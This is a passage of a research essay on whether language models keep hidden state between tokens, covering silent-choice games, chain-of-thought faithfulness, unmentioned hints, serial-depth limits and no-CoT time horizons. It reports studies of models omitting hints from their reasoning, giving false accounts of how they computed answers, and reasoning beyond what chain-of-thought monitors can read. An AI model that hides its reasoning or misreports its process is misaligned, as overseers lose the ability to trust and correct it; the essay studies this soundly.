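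This is a good objection to calling the ability introspection, but it has less bearing on whether models use stored vectors. If vectors from the previous turn cause a model to say that something is odd, the model has used them, even if it is wrong about what happened. How models do this is still unclear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that Lindsey did not investigate the mechanisms behind his detection results.

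### Choosing a number in silence

In all these experiments, the content came from the text or the researchers. To choose a number silently, a model has to come up with the content itself and then stick to it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a standard reply that the model had done so, they asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, each in a separate copy of the conversation, 200 times per number. An honest player who has settled on a number says yes to that number only. The probabilities of "yes" should therefore satisfy

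$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{“Is it } i\text{?”})=1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. They denied nearly every number, including whichever one they were supposed to be thinking of.

One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 when choosing from ten numbers, close to the perfect score of 1, but this seems to be a coincidence. Every copy had the same text up to the question and therefore the same cache, so a stored number would have been the same in all of them. The probability of a yes to each number should then have been close to zero or one. Instead, the model said yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of copies, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. Its score was also far from 1 with other ranges, at 2.18 for three numbers and 0.08 for 20.

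A hidden choice is consistent only if the text up to "ready" leads the model to one particular number and every later answer depends on that number. The model could store the number and look it up, or work it out again each time from the same early text. Either would work, as long as the later questions didn't change the result.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a game of twenty questions with a model that hasn't settled on an object. When the user asks what the object was, several objects may fit all the answers so far, each with a sizeable probability, and the program draws one of them. If the user asks for the reply again, the program may draw a different object that fits just as well. A model that had settled on an object would give it nearly all the probability, and repeated draws would agree. Repeating the reply at temperature zero doesn't test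 this, because the program then picks the most probable object every time, even if the model never settled on one.

Consistent answers also don't prove that the model chose a word in advance. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses a version of the game in which the model loses as soon as it contradicts itself, but a model that invents its word at the end can still win.

Contradictions can also have other causes. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself in 86.5 percent of games. When they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent. Most of its failures can therefore be explained without assuming that it lacked hidden memory.

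### Whether later models do better

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used a better test. A model hosted a game of Hangman, and after four turns the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. They then took five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one, and asked in a separate copy for each whether it was the secret word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

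Four open models that reason in writing before they reply passed in 2 to 12 percent of games when the program deleted this reasoning after each turn, and in 82 to 98 percent when it kept the reasoning. The improvement came from what the models had written, not from a choice they had made silently.

Chat products often delete hidden reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues document similar failures in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, late-2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. Deletion may also explain why Gemini 3, having written down 42 in the guessing game, answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, since the number may no longer have been in its input.

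Written reasoning can also let a model put off a choice it was told to make earlier. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, models had to pick four numbers silently and rearrange them over several turns. Most did very badly without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 trials. But the model could have picked its numbers at the end, after seeing all the instructions.

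### A state that the words do not fix

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model working only from the public conversation cannot both keep its word secret and answer consistently. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter A. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, so it cannot be right for both words.

But the host only has to answer correctly for the word it has chosen. A host that always chooses "jazz" needs only the conversation, never contradicts itself, and can keep the player guessing until the end. Its word could even vary from game to game if it depended on how the host happened to phrase its greeting, but unlike a person's word, it could not differ between two games with identical wording.

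A transformer could therefore make a choice that is hidden from the user, but the models in these tests rarely did. Huang and colleagues conclude that language models lack persistent internal states. That conclusion is too broad, because models can answer questions about codes whose text and cache entries are both gone. A more likely explanation is that ordinary training does little to reward making a hidden choice. When someone in a training text says they have thought of a number, the preceding text rarely determines which one. A model that predicts such texts well should spread its probability over several numbers until one appears.

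A program can delete text but keep the vectors computed from it. Two conversations can then end in the same 512 tokens but have different caches, because one began with the code "ER" and the other with "NG". In DeLise and Cromelin's tests, Muse Glimmer could usually identify which code its conversation had begun with. The remaining text does not determine the model's state in this case, but the complete text, including the deleted part, still does.

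In a game of Hangman, if a chat program deleted the model's hidden reasoning but kept the vectors of the reply that followed, traces of the secret word could survive in them, as the passcode did in the mementos. Those traces would be lost if the program recomputed the vectors from the visible conversation.

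## Whether written reasoning shows the thinking behind an answer

If text were the only thing that passed from one token to the next, a model could not spread reasoning over many tokens without writing it down. A single forward pass could still do some unwritten work, but any result that a later pass built on would have to be in the text, even if no reader could spot it there. A chain of thought that leaves out something that shaped the answer may therefore be evidence that thinking also carries forward outside the text, depending on where the missing part took place.

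Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a test of a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. The results contradicted this picture, but a transformer's design gives no reason to expect it to hold, since the model can attend directly to the question when it writes the answer.

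Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's chain of thought. In one test, they cut it short after each sentence and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering at once, while a paraphrase worked about as well as the original. When reasoning helped this model, it helped because of its content, not because of the extra forward passes or the exact phrasing.

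### Hints that models use and don't mention

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of models trained to reason at length. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

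*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 498 questions and 12 models with public weights, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It had no clear relation to model size but depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
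| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent.

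When a model didn't mention the hint, the hint may not have influenced its answer. Young counted a hint as influential whenever the answer changed to the one it suggested, but a small change in a prompt can change an answer by accident. In such cases, the model would be right not to mention the hint. Only 650 answers changed with the claim about an earlier conversation, compared with 3,232 with the stolen answer key, so accidental changes could make up a larger share of the 650 and lower that hint's score.

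Whether the hint is missing from the reasoning or only from the final reply also matters to the question of what carries forward. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent of the cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning. The user might never see them, but they were in the text from which the model computed its answer. Only the 11.8 percent of cases with no such words in either place suggest an influence outside the text.

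A chain of thought that leaves out a deciding factor is not necessarily false, since the steps it does include might be real steps towards the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful reasoning assumes that a model's computation could be written out neatly as a series of steps.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Looking inside a model gives a clearer case of a false account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, and another works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 would fit both. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of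 adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Other models also use methods that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating around it. In Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a model adds 6 and 8 by finding several remainders of the sum at once, such as 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 5. Together, the remainders identify the answer.

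This work happens outside the text, but it doesn't have to last from one token to the next, because a single forward pass can compute the whole sum across its layers. If anything, Claude's explanation is slight evidence against persistence, because the keys and values from the addition were still in the cache when Claude wrote it, and Claude evidently didn't use them to describe its method. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but have to find their own way of doing arithmetic.

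In the same work, researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards over many tokens, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. A person who did this would be keeping a goal in mind. Claude may have done so too, but the hint was still in the prompt, so it could instead have looked up the goal again at every step.

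### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, the text may only justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning in five small models. The probes predicted whether a model would find an anachronism in a statement with a score of at least 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

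As with the probes that predicted an animal in a story, this might be a good forecast rather than a stored decision. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models' vectors towards the opposite answer. Many answers flipped, and the models wrote false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers applied the push at every token the models wrote, so the experiment shows that the vectors influence the answer but doesn't show that a decision made at the start lasted until the end.

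*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the decision to use a tool, meaning an outside program that the model can call. Probes predicted this decision with a score above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. They too kept pushing while the model wrote.

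A decision can also form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose choice was no easier to predict from its vectors than from the text for at least the first three quarters of its reasoning. The probe's score then rose from about 0.68 to 0.976 by the end, but by then the probe might have been detecting a decision already expressed in the text.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a second language model that read the reasoning so far and tried to identify the answer reached. On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate. Probes that used the vector at a single token did little better than chance, while those that combined vectors from all the tokens so far succeeded. This suggests that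 only some tokens carried the answer, although later positions could have looked it up there.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models answer after each sentence of their reasoning to find when the answer settled. They kept only cases where reasoning had made a large difference. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43 to 68 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models often continued to write out doubts and checks after the answer had stopped changing.

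Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered numbers up to the decisive sentence and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs. When they altered only the numbers after that sentence, it kept its answer in 95 percent. They describe the later reasoning as having little or no influence. But in the second case, the model could still read all the correct working up to that point. The altered numbers may have had little effect because the text already contained what the model needed, so the result is not evidence that it was holding the answer outside the text.

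### When the steps have to be written down

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, argued in August 2025 that the clues in the hint experiments were too easy. A model can process "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" in one forward pass, so it need not write anything about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* therefore tested harder clues. One was a line of code that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The models had failed the mathematics problems ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

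The researchers first measured how well each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that the model practically never solved that way, they found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor wrote out the steps for solving it, and those three may have been labelling errors. The models did not always report using a clue, but they wrote out the steps for solving it.

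This is stronger evidence about what carries forward than a model's failure to mention a hint. The models usually wrote about the original problem too, which gave them many tokens in which to solve the clue in their stored vectors without writing out the steps. They appeared to do so in at most three of the 21,272 runs. That fits the rule that results only move up through the layers. It doesn't prove that the models were incapable of it, because they had little reason to hide their working, although METR encouraged them to in some prompts, with little effect.

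Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites both studies as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do well without it. It also cites Levy and colleagues' suggestion that a chain of thought is more a part of the computation stored outside the model than a message to a reader.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much models depend on that stored part. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

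Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty, but the kind of error seems to matter too. On the hard arithmetic task, wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases, while misleading sentences did so in less than a quarter. It is hard for a model to recover a correct number lost from a long calculation, and easier for it to dismiss a sentence claiming that some answer is obviously right.

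### How to tell a stored influence from a repeated one

Suppose a model follows the professor's hint without mentioning it. It may have picked the professor's answer at the start and stored that choice for use at later tokens. It may instead have reread the hint at each step of its reasoning, leaning towards the answer every time. Or it may have reasoned without the hint until the end and only then used it. A reader sees the same chain of thought in all three cases, but a hidden choice lasts from token to token only in the first.

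An experiment could separate these cases by keeping the words of the reasoning fixed and controlling what the model can still read when it answers. Place the hint after the question, so that it doesn't affect the question's stored vectors. Then measure how often the model gives the hinted answer in four conditions:

- $h_{\text{full}}$: the hint and the original cache are both available.
- $h_{\text{stored}}$: the program deletes the hint's keys and values just before the answer but keeps those of the reasoning.
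- $h_{\text{text}}$: the program recomputes the cache from the question and the same reasoning, without the hint.
- $h_0$: the model never sees the hint and writes its own reasoning.

The total effect of the hint is then

$$h_{\text{full}}-h_0=(h_{\text{text}}-h_0)+(h_{\text{stored}}-h_{\text{text}})+(h_{\text{full}}-h_{\text{stored}})$$

The first part comes through the words, which may favour the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The second comes through stored vectors, which contain more information than the words, and the third comes from attending directly to the hint when answering. The third part could be small even if the model normally attends to the hint, since the stored vectors might compensate when the hint is removed.

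A large second part would still not show that one early choice had lasted, because the model could have attended to the hint at every token of the reasoning and stored a fresh copy of its effect each time. To rule this out, the program would have to delete the hint before the first word of reasoning and make the model process the same words. Any influence beyond that of the words would then have to originate in vectors stored before the reasoning began. Kontonis and colleagues made comparable deletions in their memento experiment, but none of the hint studies above did.

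Researchers could also repeat the steering experiments with a single change, as in the rhyme studies. They would make the change at the last token before the reasoning and keep the words the same.

### The reasons people give for their choices

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it might have affected their choice, virtually all denied it.

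In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible cause from general knowledge, much as they would explain someone else's. They gave students a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional effect, but 86 percent of those who read it thought it had made the passage more powerful. Students who hadn't read the description predicted that it would have almost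 the same effect, so the readers' reports probably came from a shared theory about what moves people. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the real cause is obvious.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this reading, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect in the stocking experiment. A shopper could, for instance, be right that a pair had felt smoother but wrong about why.

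Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues went further in 2005 by secretly swapping what people had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13 percent of these trials, or about a quarter if later suspicions are included. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they note that although Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous, no research programme had continued its work.

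In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a line into the reasoning telling the model to leave out Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected name in 99.7 percent of its lists without the inserted line and 26.4 percent with it. When asked why the name was missing, it gave the inserted reason 5.1 percent of the time and otherwise made up another, such as giving space to less famous scientists.

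This resembles choice blindness less than it seems to. Qwen3-235B gave the hateful reason in 17.9 percent of cases but a milder inserted reason in 70.9 percent, so it could often report the cause and probably left out the hateful one because it was offensive. The people with the swapped photographs had nothing to hide and apparently didn't know about the swap. Lindsey's experiment, in which he replaced a model's answer with a random word, is a closer match. The models usually disowned the word, and people did worse with the faces, although a misplaced word like "bread" is easier to notice than one unfamiliar face in place of another.

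Claude's explanation of its addition is probably the best parallel to the shoppers' reasons. Both came after the result, and both describe how such a result usually comes about rather than how this one did. A chain of thought is different because it comes before the answer and is part of the model's input, so an error in it can change the answer. Its closest human counterpart is thinking aloud while working on a problem.

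Researchers can also run a model again on the same question without the hint, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with a shopper. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair by chance, so nobody can say which ones chose it because of its position.

A false reason also doesn't show how long a hidden influence lasted in a person. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers habitually held off on the first items they saw. A shopper who did this would have carried an unspoken reluctance from one pair to the next. But shoppers may instead have chosen the last pair simply because it was in front of them when they had to decide, and their explanation would have been just as wrong.

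## How much reasoning fits before a word is written

METR's harder clues made models write out their working, but simple hints such as a professor's opinion did not. How much a model can leave unwritten depends on how much it can work out before producing the next token. Computer scientists have proved limits on this amount for idealised transformers, and in 2026 researchers measured it in real ones.

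### Steps that have to wait for one another

The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding a thousand numbers has a low serial depth, because a large enough team could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A treasure hunt with a thousand clues, each giving the location of the next, takes a thousand rounds no matter how many people join in.

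Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with two steps each, attention and feed-forward, so a forward pass contains at most 160 of these steps in a row. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work at, like more people in the team, but no more layers. Written reasoning does add steps, because each token goes back in at the bottom. With $T$ tokens of reasoning before the answer, the limit becomes

$$160\,(T+1)$$

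so a hundred tokens raise it from 160 to 16,160.

Lunt's example is the Collatz sequence. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 27, the sequence begins 82, 41, 124, 62, and reaches 1 after 111 steps. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers that did one step per layer could not reach 1 in one forward pass. It could if it wrote down each number, because it would then need to work out only one step at a time.

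The argument depends heavily on the assumption of one step per layer. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next step is always a halving. A model that combined the two steps would need only 70 steps, which fits into 96 layers. It could also do two of these 70 steps at once by using the number's remainder after division by 4. For example, any number of the form $4m+3$ leads to $9m+8$, so with $m=6$ the model would go straight from 27 to 62. Four such rules, one for each remainder, would cut the calculation to 35 rounds, but each additional step done at once would double the number of rules.

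A model could also recall the answer, 111, instead of calculating it. The number 27 is a common textbook example because its sequence is so long, and its answer appears in many texts. A large random starting number would make a better test.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists rule out memorized answers by asking what happens as the input grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, did this for transformers with a fixed number of layers. They assumed that for a text of $n$ tokens, each number inside the model has about $\log n$ bits of precision. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not enough to store a long text in one vector.

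They proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For longer texts the circuit can have more gates, up to some fixed power of $n$, but its longest path from input to output must stay the same length. A simple procedure also has to generate the circuit for each text length, so nobody can build precomputed answers into it.

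These circuits can add and multiply long numbers. Complexity theorists believe the circuits cannot track a ball hidden under one of five cups through any number of swaps, or solve every system of linear equations. The theorems about what transformers can't do rely on that belief. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, more speculatively, that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

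The theorem applies once $n$ is large enough, but gives no threshold. The tighter result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows how much this matters. It assumes fixed precision, as real computers do, and puts transformers in a smaller class, AC⁰. Circuits in that class can't tell, for lists of every length, whether most of the digits are 1, yet a real model has no trouble with a list of 20 digits. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, but that alone doesn't make any particular question too hard for one.

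### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of working memory |
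| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, and somewhat more |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of $n$ |

A few written steps therefore add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that $\log n$ steps would help with. The five-cup problem needs about one step per swap. The model reads the whole list of swaps, then writes the ball's position after each one. Each new position depends on the current position, which is the token the model has just written, and the next swap, which it finds by attention. A feed-forward network then looks up where that swap moves the ball. The same few layers can do this for a list of any length.

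In the proof for the last row of the table, the model imitates a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token it writes records one change to the tape. To find out what a cell contains, the model looks up the most recent change to that cell. The written text contains the whole state of the calculation, but the model has to keep consulting it through stored vectors. Lunt and his critics could therefore each find the mechanism they emphasize in the proof.

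The proofs assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, and that each layer can rescale a chosen part of the residual stream on its own. More importantly, training may not find the weights that the proofs rely on. The evidence from training is encouraging, at least on small problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* reports that written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations and repeatedly squaring a number, especially in models with few layers.

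### What extra layers add

A transformer can also gain serial depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, analysed looped transformers that run a block of layers about $\log n$ times. These can follow the five cups through a list of any length. They can also tell whether a route exists between two points in a network, such as two cities with no direct flight. A transformer that finds all the direct flights can join them into journeys of two flights, then four, then eight, doubling the length each time. A model that writes out its steps needs more than about $\log n$ tokens to solve the same problems, so adding depth is more efficient. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought using as many loops as the chain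 has steps.

From this result, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could follow a machine with a fixed number of states through 107 symbols and solve the route problem for 128 points. With 80 layers, it could handle about 440,000 symbols or 2.1 billion points. Every four additional layers double the number of symbols, and every two double the number of points. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so in principle it has enough to follow the ball through more swaps than would fit in its context window of 128,000 tokens.

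This method works because a model can combine two swaps before it knows where the ball is. Collatz steps are harder to combine because the choice to halve or triple depends on the number reached so far. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers can divide small whole numbers uses seven layers for one division. A layer might therefore complete less than one Collatz step, or more than one if it has learned a shortcut. Counting layers gives an upper limit on the number of steps in a row, but is a poor guide to which problems a trained model can solve.

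### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

Think Fast, a set of benchmarks from 2026, measures this directly. The model has to answer each question at once, without any reasoning, and the researchers compare its success with how long the question takes a person. They fit a curve to the results and find the no-CoT time horizon $h$, the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

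$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}}$$

where $a$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The method corrects for lucky guesses and gives each benchmark equal weight.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a plausible range from under a minute to about an hour. The researchers used models released up to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. They used the system prompt to instruct Astra to give its answer as the first token, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

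| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The estimate's range is so wide because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite contains few long tasks that might have shown where it begins to fail. On the 31 benchmarks that need only a one-token answer, the fitted curve was nearly flat, falling from 80 percent for one-minute tasks to 50 percent for two-and-a-half-hour tasks. A small change in the scores therefore moves the 50 percent point a long way. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the data gave horizons from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest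 task in the suite.

To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon dropped to 18.7 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. When they added only three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the horizon was 43 minutes. When they added none and left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly perfected, it was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this method discards Astra's best results.

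A reader asked what justified assuming total failure when the original curve did not predict it. The researchers replied that the curve meant little when Astra had solved so many of the tasks, and that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles. The assumed failures account for the whole drop from two and a half hours to 19 minutes, so the final figure is partly a judgement about tasks nobody has tried, though it does seem unlikely that a model could do a 64-hour task without writing anything down.

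The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes using only mathematics. That is close to the estimate from the wider suite, though Astra's abilities are so uneven that a single subject could easily have given a different answer. Among the 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, its horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. AISI tests models before release to learn how well people can oversee them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

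### Questions that need several facts in a row

A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that Astra goes through the steps a person would take in that time. A chess master may see at a glance a move that a beginner needs ten minutes to find, because the master recognizes the pattern. Questions that chain several facts together are a better test of serial depth, since the model needs each answer to look up the next.

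One researcher wrote 24 problems, mostly of this kind, and gave them to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, again without written reasoning. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every problem. In four of them, the model had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and the four problems differ only in how they identify the city.

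| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birthplace" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent could be luck, but the overall decline is clear. Einstein's birthplace is almost certainly stored in Astra's weights, but the model has to retrieve it before it can look up the river, the capital and everything after that. If the layers that are good at retrieving rivers come before the one where "Ulm" appears, they can't use it. Running the same layers again would let them, which may have helped Astra, reportedly a looped transformer.

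The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers, although it may have guessed some steps. A person who knew all the facts could probably answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra fails at some two-minute tasks despite a horizon of perhaps half an hour. The long horizon seems to come partly from tasks that take people a long time because there is a lot to consider, not because the steps have to be done in order.

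### Why better prediction may bring more unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI measured perplexity in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without chain of thought, and some changes to the architecture helped too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong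 correlation between perplexity and this kind of reasoning.

A plausible reason is that base models learn by predicting each token of an existing text without first writing notes of their own. If a textbook gives the answer to a problem but leaves out the working, a model can predict the answer well only by recalling it or working it out silently. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, can by contrast reward a model for writing a long solution. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning.

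OpenAI's history roughly fits this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the progress came from later training and from models that reason in writing. Perplexity then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz warns that different tokenizers and training data can affect the scores, and that OpenAI measured them on only a small amount of text.

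Even a perfect correlation would not explain how a network fits more steps into a forward pass. A model with lower perplexity may have more layers, better shortcuts or more memorized facts. Astra's results on the multi-hop questions suggest that it gained more than memorized facts.

### Thinking before a word and thinking between words

Language models now seem able to do more before writing a single word than LeCun suggested when he compared them to someone who answers an easy question without paying attention. People also do a lot of processing before they answer, as when they recognize a face or sense that a price is wrong, and they can rarely list the steps. Astra's performance on the puzzles is more like a strong player's first impression of a chess position than a distracted reply.

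But these results give little support to the idea that a model's thought persists. On most of the benchmarks, the model writes one token and stops, so there is no later token for a thought to carry over to. A model that discarded everything after each answer would get the same score on these. Astra could solve a half-hour problem in one forward pass and still have to start again from the text in the next.

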